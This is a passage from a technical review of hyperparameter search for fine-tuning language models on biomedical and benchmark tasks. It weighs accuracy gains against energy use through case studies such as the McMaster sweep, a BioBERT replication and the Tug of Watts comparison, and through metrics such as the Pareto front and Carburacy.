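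However, the 1.4-point difference is weak evidence that the recommended settings are better. Liu and Wang set every seed to 42, so their results don't show how much of the grid's score was luck. In later experiments on RTE with similar models, scores from repeated searches had a standard deviation of about two points.

Liu and Wang write that no automatic method beat the grid in seven cases, but their final table shows six out of 13. These are ELECTRA on RTE, MRPC, SST and QNLI, and RoBERTa on RTE and CoLA. At least one method beat the grid in the other seven cases, but in two of them, both with RoBERTa, only ASHA did, and the other two methods overfitted. Several gains were also small, such as 0.2 to 0.4 points for ELECTRA on MNLI.

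Another weakness of the repair procedure is that it uses test scores to decide whether a search has overfitted and what to change next. A search that appears to succeed after two rounds has therefore been scored on the same test set several times. Anyone using the procedure on a biomedical dataset would need a second test set to get an unbiased final score.

The troubleshooting took 6.8 days on four V100 GPUs, or 27 GPU-days. At their rated 300 watts, the GPUs used at most about 196 kWh, which is more than half of the 368 kWh that Wang and colleagues used to pretrain BERT.

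Liu and Wang point out that the recommended settings "may be already extensively tuned". The developers of ELECTRA and RoBERTa had presumably run their own searches, so a three-trial grid appears to need little compute because the count leaves out those earlier trials. The energy they used can be spread over everyone who downloads the model. The result does not show that a search is useless for a new model, or for a kind of text that the developers never tried.

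### How often searches overfit

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, which reanalysed published search records, most of them for models of tabular data. A search is overtuned if its final setting is worse on the test set than one it had selected earlier. Relative overtuning is this loss divided by the largest improvement the search had made over its first setting. If the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later choice reaches 16% and the final choice has 17%, the search has lost one of the four points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting.

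About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.1 points or not at all, so the share of all searches that gained nothing is considerably higher than 10%.

Schneider and colleagues' statistical model of 14,400 random searches, each with 500 trials, implies that the odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Compared with a single validation set, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds by 25%, and repeating it five times lowered them by 38%. The five rounds take about 20 times as much training computation as a single validation set. With a few hundred labelled abstracts, each run is so short that one round of cross-validation is often practical.

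Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters on the test set. This is common on GLUE because its official test labels are secret, so many papers choose and report on the same development set. Fregonara et al. fine-tuned eight pretrained models of 12 to 142 million parameters, including BERT, on three GLUE tasks. For each model and task, they made 30 random splits of the data and ran 30 random trials on each split. They compared the test scores of the trial with the best validation score and the trial with the best test score.

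| Dataset | Examples | Average inflation (points) | Average standard deviation between repeats (points) | Models that would overtake a rival if they alone were tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5 of 8 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 of 8 |

When all eight models were tuned on the test set, the best model stayed the same on every task, and the only changes in ranking were one swap between neighbouring models on MRPC and one on CoLA. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-tuned results are still useful for comparing models. The inflation matters more when judging a search, because a single run at default settings has none. Comparing that run with a test-tuned winner would overstate the search's gain on RTE by 1.8 points on average. The experiment covers only random search with 30 trials, and Fregonara and colleagues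 warn that methods that learn from earlier trials could inflate scores more.

They also estimated how much of the variation between trials came from each hyperparameter. The learning rate accounted for 24 to 32% and the seed for 16 to 28%, depending on the benchmark. So in a typical search over sensible ranges, the seed matters nearly as much as the learning rate, the most important setting.

### Larger models

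Results for larger models tuned with LoRA are mixed. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compares two ways of tuning eight hyperparameters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on sentiment classification. A search guided by language-model agents reached an average test accuracy of 92.4% (±0.3 points over three runs), while a Bayesian search reached 92.2%. The difference is about two of the 872 test sentences, so it could easily be chance. The agents needed only about nine training runs, roughly half as many as the Bayesian search. This saving in training runs is more convincing than the accuracy gain, but it does not account for the energy the agents used.

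*PLoRA* (2025) reports much larger effects on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept the others at their best values. Accuracy differed by up to 14.2% between learning rates, 13.1% between LoRA ranks and 11.3% between batch sizes, and the best settings changed with the task and the model. These are gaps between the best and worst values, so the gain over a sensible default would be smaller.

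Baek and colleagues made a harder comparison by starting from the settings recommended for PiSSA, which its developers had tuned specifically. Their search still improved on those settings across several models, and on the published results for every LoRA variant they tried. This is the best evidence here that Liu and Wang's result is not a general rule. Recommended settings can be harder to beat on the models and tasks they were tuned for than on others.

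### Four checks

A reader can test a claimed gain, or plan a search that will stand up to scrutiny, with four checks.

1. **Is there a score at default settings?** The gain from a search is the difference between the tuned model and the same model at its recommended settings, both on the test set. Making the default the first trial costs one run. Without it, nobody can tell whether the search helped.
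2. **Did each model have the same budget?** If model A had 60 random trials and model B had 20, the expected-best formula can reduce A's validation result to 20 trials. A model that wins with the smaller budget has a sound claim, because more trials would only help it. A model that wins with the larger budget may owe its lead to the extra trials. Lee and colleagues' comparison of LoRA variants, in which most of the differences vanished once each method had a tuned learning rate, shows how much this can matter.
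3. **Are there several new seeds?** Train the winning settings and the default settings again with, say, five new seeds each, and compare the averages. Leave out the run that won the search, because it was selected partly for its luck. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a difference of less than about 1.5 points between two averages of five could easily be chance. With ten seeds each, the limit falls to about 0.9 points. For the 27-trial search on short sentences, ten extra nine-epoch runs would add 0.44 kWh to the 1.2 kWh of the grid.
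4. **Did the test set stay untouched?** Researchers should use it once, after they have fixed the settings, the number of epochs and the choice of model. If a dataset has only a training set and a development set, they can choose by cross-validation on the training set and keep the development set for the final score. A paper that reports the best development score after a search gives the reader an upper estimate.

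## What tuning has cost and gained on biomedical tasks

A search at McMaster University in Canada took 5,162 GPU-hours to choose a model that sorts clinical papers into four types. The chosen model scored about one point higher than an average run with sensible settings. Searches on a hundred labelled examples use a kilowatt-hour or two. On datasets that small, the choice of settings and the choice of pretrained model can each change the score by several points.

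### The McMaster sweep

*Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers* (Zhou, Lokker and colleagues, 2026) used 162,380 papers from a McMaster service that selects new research for clinicians. Experts had labelled each paper as an original study, a review, an evidence-based guideline or a nonexperimental paper, such as a case study or commentary. The models' input was only the title and abstract. The researchers used 80% of the papers for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

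The team ran every combination of six settings, which makes 7 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 runs. The table shows how much the average validation F1 differed between the values of each setting:

| Setting | Values | Average F1, lowest to highest | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | on, off | 88.9 to 90.3 | 1.4 |
| Learning rate | 1, 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 89.2 to 90.1 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained model | seven biomedical and scientific models | 89.4 to 89.8 | 0.4 |
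| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 89.5 to 89.7 | 0.2 |
| Warmup | 5%, 10% and 20% of the run | 89.5 to 89.7 | 0.2 |
| Weight decay | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 | 89.6 for all three | 0 |

Class weights, which make mistakes on rare classes count for more during training, lowered the average F1, even though guidelines were only 1.8% of the papers. With the weights, the models found more of the rare papers but also mislabelled more of the common ones. The lowest learning rate did best. The seven pretrained models, which included BioBERT, SciBERT and PubMedBERT, performed almost equally well.

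### The energy of 1,890 runs

Each run used one V100 GPU and took 2.73 hours on average. Zhou, Lokker and colleagues report no energy figure, but the GPU-hours give an estimate. At the V100's rated 300 watts, the sweep's 5,162 hours come to 1,550 kWh for the GPUs alone. If the whole server drew 500 watts per run, about what Wang and colleagues' machine drew with one GPU training, the sweep used 2,600 kWh. These estimates are roughly four to seven times the 368 kWh that Wang and colleagues measured for pretraining BERT-base. The sweep also took 2.7 times the GPU-hours that Gu and colleagues needed to pretrain PubMedBERT from scratch on the same type of GPU.

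Someone planning this sweep from per-example figures could easily have expected less. Wang and colleagues' rates for texts of 128 to 336 tokens are 0.0012 to 0.0030 kWh per 1,000 examples, and at those rates one epoch of all 1,890 runs takes 300 to 740 kWh. That is already comparable to pretraining BERT, but it is too low for two reasons:

- A run stopped early only after three epochs in a row without improvement, so every run lasted at least four epochs. The maximum was ten.
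- The code padded every text to 512 tokens.

With both corrections and four epochs per run, the McMaster runs would take 4,500 kWh at the rate of Wang and colleagues' RTX 8000. This is too high, because each V100 would have to draw almost 900 watts. The McMaster runs did much of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which saves time and energy. Wang and colleagues measured a rate about a third as high on the A100 for long texts, which gives 1,440 kWh, close to the estimate from GPU-hours. The estimate from GPU-hours is more reliable, because the recorded hours already include the real number of epochs.

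Some of this energy went to padding. As a rule of thumb, 512 tokens hold about 400 words, so a 250-word abstract has about 320 tokens and the other 192 positions are padding. Batching texts of similar length would have avoided most of this padding.

The emissions were probably small, since the cluster was in British Columbia, where dams generate most of the electricity. At 10 g of CO2e per kWh, using 1,550 kWh emits about 16 kg. At the world average of 475 g, the same amount of electricity would emit about 740 kg.

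### What the sweep gained

Zhou, Lokker and colleagues give no score for default settings, so the gain from tuning has to be estimated by comparing the best run with an ordinary one. The best run by F1, a BioBERT model, scored 91.4 on the validation set and 90.7 on the test set. Runs without class weights averaged 90.3 on the validation set. The best of 1,890 runs therefore beat the average run without class weights by 1.1 points on the validation set, and would probably beat it by less than half a point on new papers from the same source.

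The winning configuration had a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the value with the lowest average score, which suggests that luck played a part. A different configuration came first on each of the ten metrics, which also suggests luck. The researchers advise against a weight decay of 0.015 and a batch size of 16, but five of the ten winners had that weight decay and two had that batch size.

Warmup and weight decay multiplied the number of runs by nine, and neither moved the average F1 by more than 0.2 points. Fixing both would have left 210 runs and about 170 kWh. Searching only the pretrained model, class weights and learning rate, the settings that did move the average F1 by more than 0.2 points, needs 42 runs and 34 kWh, about 2% of the energy of the full sweep. Averages can hide settings that work unusually well together, but the ten different winning combinations are little evidence of this.

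### The drop on older papers

The team also tested the selected models on Clinical Hedges, a set of 48,044 papers from 2000 that the same McMaster unit had labelled. The three models with the best validation scores on the main metrics averaged F1 scores of 90.4 to 91.0 on the test set and 81.7 to 82.6 on Clinical Hedges.

Those averages understate the drop because Clinical Hedges has no guidelines, the hardest class for the models. Over the three classes that both sets share, the models averaged about 94 on the test set and 11 to 12 points lower on Clinical Hedges. The F1 for reviews fell most, from about 96 to between 66 and 69.

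Part of the fall comes from the mix of papers. Reviews made up 25% of the test set but only 6% of Clinical Hedges, and the same rate of false alarms lowers precision much more when reviews are rarer. The researchers also suggest that labelling criteria and the way journals structure papers have changed since 2000. The fall was about ten times the difference between the best run and an ordinary one, and tuning on recent papers would not have revealed it.

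### The smaller search a year earlier

The same group had already run a search with warmup and weight decay fixed. In *Benchmarking domain-specific pretrained language models to identify the best model*, Zhou, Parrish and colleagues (2025) trained the same seven models on 42,575 papers to judge whether a clinical trial report meets McMaster's standards for rigorous methods. Across the seven models, three learning rates, five batch sizes and class weights on or off gave 210 configurations. The team ran each with three seeds, for 630 runs.

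They did not report GPU-hours. If time per run grew in proportion to the training set, the 630 runs used about 560 GPU-hours and 170 kWh, a ninth of the energy of the later sweep. They wrote that a larger grid would take too much computing and suggested Bayesian optimisation or Hyperband, which runs successive halving with several schedules of cuts. The 2026 study instead used a grid nine times as large on three times as many papers.

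The choice of pretrained model again made little difference. Average F1 ranged from 89.1 for one version of SciBERT to 90.0 for BioLinkBERT, whose pretraining also used citation links between papers. Class weights changed each model's average by at most 0.2 points.

When the study repeated runs with different seeds, validation loss for the same configuration differed by an average of 0.061 between the best and worst seeds. The average losses of the best and worst pretrained models differed by only 0.036. Averaging over many runs can separate the models, but one run per configuration is not enough to identify the best configuration. Zhou, Parrish and colleagues nevertheless thought it unlikely that averaging over seeds would have changed which models they selected.

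The best decision threshold, the probability above which the model classifies a paper as rigorous, also varied with the seed. For most methods of choosing the threshold, the average difference between seeds was at least 0.239. Someone who retrains the winning configuration with a new seed should therefore choose the threshold again.

This study measured how much of the drop in F1 on older papers came from the class mix. The model with the best F1 scored 90.1 on the test set but 63.6 on Clinical Hedges, where only 24% of the trials were rigorous, compared with 60% in the training set. When the team removed non-rigorous trials from Clinical Hedges until the proportions matched, F1 rose to 84.4. On papers from 2024 it was 84.9. The class mix therefore explains most of the drop on Clinical Hedges, but a gap of five to six points remains on both older and newer papers.

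### Searching with 100 labelled examples

In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuned models with GPT-3 in the common situation where a laboratory has labelled only 100 examples. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, received a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. The tests covered five entity recognition and three relation extraction datasets from BLURB.

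Many earlier comparisons had used large validation sets to choose settings, which someone with 100 labels would not have. The researchers therefore made every choice within the 100 examples. They used five-fold cross-validation for the fine-tuning settings and leave-one-out cross-validation for GPT-3's prompts. The fine-tuning grid had 48 combinations of four learning rates, two batch sizes, two warmup values and three weight decays. They also chose among five stopping points, but a single run to the last one can be scored at all five.

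One search therefore took 48 × 5 = 240 runs. The team repeated it for three different sets of 100 examples on each of the eight datasets, so each pretrained model needed 24 searches and 5,760 runs. They reported GPU-hours for each model. The energy column assumes that the RTX 2080 Ti cards drew their rated 250 watts throughout:

| Model | GPU-hours | Energy at rated power (kWh) | Entity recognition, average F1 | Relation extraction, average F1 |
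|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT-base | 138 | 35 | 68.2 | 39.9 |
| BioBERT-large | 344 | 86 | 67.1 | 41.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 338 | 85 | 67.2 | 47.4 |

A single PubMedBERT search on one dataset took under six GPU-hours and at most 1.4 kWh. These figures come from totals that probably include extra experiments with 200 and 500 examples, so the true figures may be lower.

Each PubMedBERT run took about 86 seconds. If a run trained on 80 examples for 25 epochs, the per-example rates from the BERT measurements give 6 to 14 kWh for all 5,760 runs, well below the 35 kWh in the table. The cards would have drawn less than their rated power while loading models and data, so the real figure is probably between the two estimates. Ribeiro and colleagues' shortest runs also used a large share of their energy on these fixed steps. For searches on tiny datasets, GPU-hours are a better guide to energy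 use than the number of examples.

The study has no run at default settings, so it is unknown how much the 48-way search improved the scores. The choice of pretrained model clearly affected them. PubMedBERT-base had the best average on entity recognition with 40% of the GPU-hours of the large models, and it scored more than five points above the base-size versions of BioBERT and RoBERTa. On relation extraction, RoBERTa-large, a general model, beat PubMedBERT by 7.5 points. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that entity recognition depends on knowing the vocabulary, while relation extraction needs more general understanding of sentences.

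Scores also depended on which 100 examples the models were trained on. On the NCBI-disease dataset, BioBERT-large averaged 63.0 over the three training sets, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. More labels would probably have raised scores more than better settings. Disease and gene recognition scores were in the 50s and 60s with 100 examples, while models trained on the full datasets usually reach the 80s.

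All three fine-tuned models beat GPT-3, by about 16 points on entity recognition and 4 to 11 on relation extraction. Using GPT-3 cost about $1,500. That comparison is now out of date because models have improved greatly. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, a later comparison that includes GPT-4, still uses fine-tuned models such as PubMedBERT as baselines, but notes that large language models may do better when labels are scarce.

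### Replicating BioBERT

BioBERT's developers reported that extra pretraining on biomedical papers improved BERT's scores on biomedical tasks. Grouchy, Jain and colleagues (2021) repeated part of that work in *An Experimental Evaluation of Transformer-Based Language Models in the Biomedical Domain*. They continued pretraining BERT-base on about 200 million sentences from PubMed abstracts, then fine-tuned both the original and the new model on the same tasks.

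For entity recognition they fixed the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and repeated each experiment several times:

| Dataset | BERT-base | BERT-base with PubMed pretraining | BioBERT study: BERT-base | BioBERT study: with PubMed pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 84.1 ± 2.1 | 80.3 ± 2.4 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| JNLPBA (genes and proteins) | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 75.2 ± 3.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Species-800 | 78.4 ± 7.9 | 74.6 ± 5.3 | 71.6 | 74.1 |

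The numbers after ± are standard deviations between runs. Ordinary BERT was ahead on all three datasets, but the runs varied by 2 to 8 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The original result is uncertain for the same reason. On Species-800, Grouchy and colleagues' BERT-base scored nearly seven points higher than BERT-base in the BioBERT study, and the gain that study reported from PubMed pretraining was only 2.4 points.

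On relation extraction, the PubMed model scored 81.5 against 79.6 for BERT-base. Each figure is the best validation score from several runs, so it is somewhat inflated by that selection.

### A better-tuned baseline

The question-answering experiments show most clearly how tuning can change a comparison. Grouchy and colleagues first tuned the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs on SQuAD, a large general question-answering dataset. They then applied these settings to BioASQ, which has only a few hundred training questions. BERT-large did best on BioASQ with 20 epochs, far more than the usual one to three, while BERT-base did best with four.

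BioASQ has three scores. Strict accuracy counts only the model's first answer, and lenient accuracy counts a correct answer anywhere in its list. Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit the higher the correct answer appears. These are averages over the test sets from three years of the competition, recalculated because three of the printed averages do not match the yearly scores:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank |
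|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, BioBERT study | 33.4 | 49.6 | 39.6 |
| BERT-base with PubMed, BioBERT study | 38.9 | 54.0 | 44.9 |
| BERT-base, Grouchy and colleagues | 36.5 | 53.6 | 43.9 |
| BERT-large, Grouchy and colleagues | 36.9 | 54.0 | 43.9 |
| BERT-base with PubMed, Grouchy and colleagues | 38.4 | 55.1 | 45.1 |

In the BioBERT study, PubMed pretraining added 4.3 to 5.5 points. Grouchy and colleagues' tuning raised plain BERT-base by 3.1 to 4.3 points without any biomedical pretraining, and their own PubMed model scored only 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than this tuned baseline. Much of the apparent benefit of biomedical pretraining may therefore have come from comparing it with an undertuned baseline. However, their PubMed model may have been weaker than BioBERT, and they describe no separate validation set for choosing the number of epochs on BioASQ, so the tuned scores may be somewhat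 too high.

BERT-large came close to BioBERT, but its strict accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than BERT-base's, and its mean reciprocal rank was the same. If an epoch takes three times as long on the large model, as in the DUVEL runs, 20 epochs on BERT-large take about 15 times as much computation as four on BERT-base.

On PubMedQA, their four models had accuracies between 55.2% and 57.3%, and they called the benefit of biomedical pretraining minimal. But BERT-base had apparently learned to give the same answer to every question. Its accuracy was 55.20% and its F1, averaged over yes, no and maybe, was 23.71, which is exactly the F1 of a model that always gives one answer and is right 55.2% of the time. The other three models were not much better. Dodge and colleagues saw this kind of failed run on small datasets, and it makes the comparison nearly useless as evidence about pretraining.

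Grouchy and colleagues concluded that the improvement from domain-specific pretraining "may not justify the high cost", but they measured neither energy nor GPU-hours. Their conclusion applies mainly to organisations considering pretraining their own model, for example because their documents are confidential, since anyone who can download BioBERT pays nothing extra for its pretraining.

### Remedies for unstable fine-tuning

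A poor result on a small dataset can come from the way fine-tuning changes the model, and more trials of the usual settings may not fix it. Tinn and colleagues tested several remedies on biomedical tasks and found that the best one depended on the pretrained model and the task:

| Remedy | What it does | Where it helped most | Effect on computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing lower layers | Leaves the layers nearest the input unchanged | BERT-base models | Less per epoch |
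| Layerwise learning-rate decay | Trains lower layers with smaller learning rates | BERT-large and ELECTRA models | Almost none |
| Reinitialising top layers | Resets the layers nearest the output to random values before training | Small text-similarity tasks such as BIOSSES | Almost none per epoch |

The reasoning behind the first two methods is that the lower layers hold general knowledge of language, which a few dozen updates on a small dataset can more easily damage than improve. Reinitialising resets the top layers, which have adapted most closely to the pretraining task, so that the model can relearn them for the new one.

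Layerwise decay multiplies the learning rate by a fixed factor for each step down through the layers:

rate for layer k = top rate × d^(L − k)

L is the number of layers and d is the decay factor. With a top rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and d = 0.9, the bottom layer of a 12-layer model trains at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a third of the top rate. In a 24-layer model such as BERT-large, the bottom layer trains at 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, less than a tenth of the top rate. The same value of d therefore protects the lower layers of a deeper model much more strongly.

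Picking one of these remedies according to the type of model adds little computation, but searching over all of them takes much more. Trying the three remedies and ordinary fine-tuning with each of the 18 hyperparameter combinations that Devlin and colleagues recommended would take 72 trials. For a base-size model, freezing the lower layers is a reasonable first choice, given Tinn and colleagues' results.

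They found that models with a biomedical vocabulary and biomedical pretraining were more robust to fine-tune. On BIOSSES, the choice of model mattered more than raising the epoch limit, which improved the ELECTRA model's score by 30 points but still left it 13 points behind the model with standard BERT pretraining.

A later paper, *Fine-tuning Strategies for Classifying Community-Engaged Research Studies Using Transformer-Based Models*, compares BERT, a clinical version of BERT and a multilingual model on a small classification task. The models performed better when the learning rate varied by layer, and the clinical model had the best accuracy and F1.

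Some researchers adopt such a setting and skip the search. *Leveraging pre-trained language models for mining microbiome-disease relationships* fine-tuned BERT, PubMedBERT and similar models for seven epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay factor of 0.9. Each model took about 30 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti and used at most 0.13 kWh. One of the PubMedBERT searches by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used up to 11 times as much energy on the same type of card, though on a far smaller training set.

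### Settings or pretrained model

The studies used different tasks and metrics, so only rough comparisons between them make sense. All effects in the table are in points on a 100-point scale:

| Study | Training examples | Effect of settings | Effect of pretrained model | GPU-hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Lokker and colleagues | 129,904 | 1.4 (class weights), 0.9 (learning rate) | 0.4 | 5,162 |
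| Zhou, Parrish and colleagues | 42,575 | up to 0.2 (class weights) | 0.8 to 0.9 | none |
| Grouchy and colleagues, BioASQ | a few hundred | 3.1 to 4.3 | 1.2 to 1.9 | none |
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | 100 | unknown | 5.6 (entities), 7.5 (relations) | 820 |
| Tinn and colleagues, BIOSSES | 64 | 30 (ELECTRA), 1 (standard BERT) | 13 | none |

Neither the settings nor the choice among biomedical models changed F1 by more than about 1.5 points on average when there were tens of thousands of labelled papers. Both could have large effects with a few hundred examples or fewer. Settings had the larger effect in Grouchy and colleagues' question-answering tests. The choice of pretrained model mattered more on BIOSSES, where the ELECTRA model started 43 points behind the one with standard BERT pretraining and longer training recovered only 30 of those points. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues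 did not measure the effect of settings.

Tuning uses more energy on larger datasets, where it tends to improve accuracy less. A training run on 130,000 abstracts takes hours, while a run on 100 sentences takes a minute or two. The 2026 McMaster sweep used about 1,100 times as much energy as one PubMedBERT search on 100 examples, even though tuning had the least room to improve results on its dataset. A researcher with a large dataset can usually stop after trying a few learning rates, and one with a small dataset can compare several pretrained models and repeat the runs with new seeds without using much energy.

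None of the five papers reports energy or emissions. The two that give GPU-hours also name the GPU, which is enough for a rough estimate. For the other three, the number of runs or epochs is the only indication of how much computing the tuning took.

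## Deciding whether the accuracy justifies the cost

In *Tug of Watts*, fine-tuning Qwen3 14B on medical questions used 2.75 kWh and raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 81.0%. The same procedure used 0.45 kWh on Llama 3.2 3B and raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point. Few people would find either case hard to judge, but many others fall in between. Researchers have proposed several formulas to weigh accuracy against energy, but these often disagree, and *Tug of Watts* covers enough models to show why.

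### Thirteen models before and after fine-tuning

Sudhi and colleagues tested 13 models on nine sets of medical questions, first as downloaded and then after one LoRA run each. They did not search over hyperparameters, so the fine-tuning column shows the energy of a single trial. A test pass means answering all the test questions once.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fine-tuning (kWh) | kWh per point gained | Test pass before (kWh) | Test pass after (kWh) |
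|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 24.9 | 27.3 | 0.069 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.7 | 49.5 | 0.255 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.3 | 30.2 | 0.257 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.7 | 43.8 | 0.205 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8 | 62.2 | 0.353 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 0.617 | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 61.3 | 0.450 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
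| Gemma 3 4B | 55.2 | 64.0 | 0.820 | 0.09 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 1.071 | 0.19 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 70.7 | 1.072 | 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.1 | 76.9 | 1.986 | 0.20 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.1 | 75.4 | 1.367 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.7 | 81.0 | 2.752 | 0.44 | 0.077 | 0.089 |

The average accuracy depends heavily on one benchmark. Six of the nine sets are medical subsets of MMLU, a general exam benchmark, so they make up two thirds of the average despite having only 1,089 questions in total. Qwen3 14B gained an average of 8.4 points on these subsets, compared with 3.4 on PubMedQA, 1.7 on MedMCQA and 1.0 on MedQA. If MMLU counted as one set out of four, the model's gain would fall from 6.3 points to 3.6, and the energy used per point would rise from 0.44 kWh to 0.76.

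The scoring method may also have inflated the MMLU gain. On MMLU the model had to write out the right option word, while on the other sets the software compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format rather than medicine.

The error margin of about 3 points printed with each average is the typical error for one of the nine sets. The average of all nine has a standard error about a third as large, or roughly 1 point. The gains of Llama 3.2 3B (0.5 points), Qwen3 0.6B (0.8) and Llama 3.1 8B (1.1) are therefore too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the other gains are clearly larger than the error, although each comes from a single training run.

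### Extra energy per extra point

The simplest measure divides the additional energy by the additional accuracy:

energy per point = (energy of B − energy of A) / (score of B − score of A)

In the table, A is the model as downloaded and B is the same model after fine-tuning. The energy used per point of accuracy gained doesn't account for the model's starting accuracy. Gemma 3 270M had the lowest figure, 0.03 kWh per point, but after fine-tuning it still answered only 27% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

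Energy per point gained is also unstable when the gain is small. For Llama 3.2 3B it is 0.98 kWh, but the measured gain has an error of about 1.5 points, so the true figure could be 0.2 kWh, or there could be no gain at all.

Energy per point gained is most useful for deciding whether to extend a search. The 30-trial search that used about 0.9 kWh averaged 0.03 kWh per trial. At that rate, if trial scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, going from five trials to 30 uses about 0.8 kWh for each point added to the expected best validation score, and going from 30 to 100 uses over 4 kWh per point. The average over all 100 trials, about 1.2 kWh per point above a typical trial, hides how little the last 70 add.

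### Accuracy per kWh

Dividing a model's whole score by its energy use gives the points it achieves per kWh. Kaplan, Keim and colleagues, in *Responsible and Sustainable AI*, instead divide emissions by score to get grams of CO2e per unit of F1, where lower is better.

By this measure, the best model in the table is Llama 3.2 1B before fine-tuning, with about 3,400 points per kWh of inference, although it answers 59% of the questions wrongly. Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning has about 900. The ranking depends mostly on energy use, which varies more than sevenfold across these models, while accuracy varies only about threefold. A program that guessed at random would rank above all of them because it would use almost no energy.

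Kaplan and colleagues used language models to sort 153 abstracts of software papers into 13 classes. A fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 of 12.5 and emitted 2.6 g of CO2e, while Mistral 7B, prompted without any training, reached 30.8 and emitted 8.9 g. BERT emitted less per point of F1 (0.21 g against 0.29 g), but Mistral's F1 was about two and a half times as high.

They also proposed a version that starts from a baseline, which is the worst model in the comparison:

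score = (F1 − F1 of the baseline) × (CO2e of the baseline / CO2e of the model)

With the worst model as the baseline, that model always scores zero, however little energy it uses. But the other models' scores then depend on which model is worst. Among the five fine-tuned models, XLNet was the baseline, and BERT scored 0.0336 and DeBERTa 0.0332. Without XLNet, the baseline would be SciBERT, and DeBERTa would score higher than BERT (0.024 against 0.021), although neither model had changed.

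### The Pareto front

A Pareto front compares models on accuracy and energy without combining the two in a formula. A model is on the front if no other model is more accurate without using more energy, or uses less energy without being less accurate. Anyone choosing between models on these two measures can ignore the rest.

Of the 26 versions in *Tug of Watts*, nine are on the front, four as downloaded and five fine-tuned. The front does not help with choosing among the nine, and it ignores the size of the differences between versions. Qwen3 0.6B is on the front because its test pass used about 1% less energy than that of Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 12 points higher. Qwen3 4B as downloaded is off the front, although it scored only 1 point lower than Llama 3.1 8B and used only 0.002 kWh more.

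Sudhi and colleagues counted only the energy of the test pass and left out the fine-tuning energy, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Adding it changes the front, and the result depends on how much use the model gets:

| Energy counted | On the front as downloaded | On the front after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One test pass plus fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B |
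| 100 test passes plus fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B |
| Test passes only | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B |

For a single pass, fine-tuning any model smaller than 8B is a waste of energy, because the downloaded Qwen3 14B is more accurate and uses 0.077 kWh in total. After about 200 passes the front is the same as without the fine-tuning energy. The study's list of datasets has 4,862 test questions, so 200 passes are about a million questions. (The text gives a total of 3,773, so these conversions are rough.)

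### The Carburacy score

Moro, Ragazzi and Valgimigli (2023), in *Carburacy*, combine accuracy and emissions in one number between 0 and 1:

Carburacy = e^(log_α R) / (1 + β × C)

R is the model's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the CO2 emitted in training, in kilograms. The user chooses α and β. Raising β makes emissions count for more, and raising α makes gains at low scores count for more relative to gains at high scores. With the default α = 10, raising R from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.10 to the numerator, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.03.

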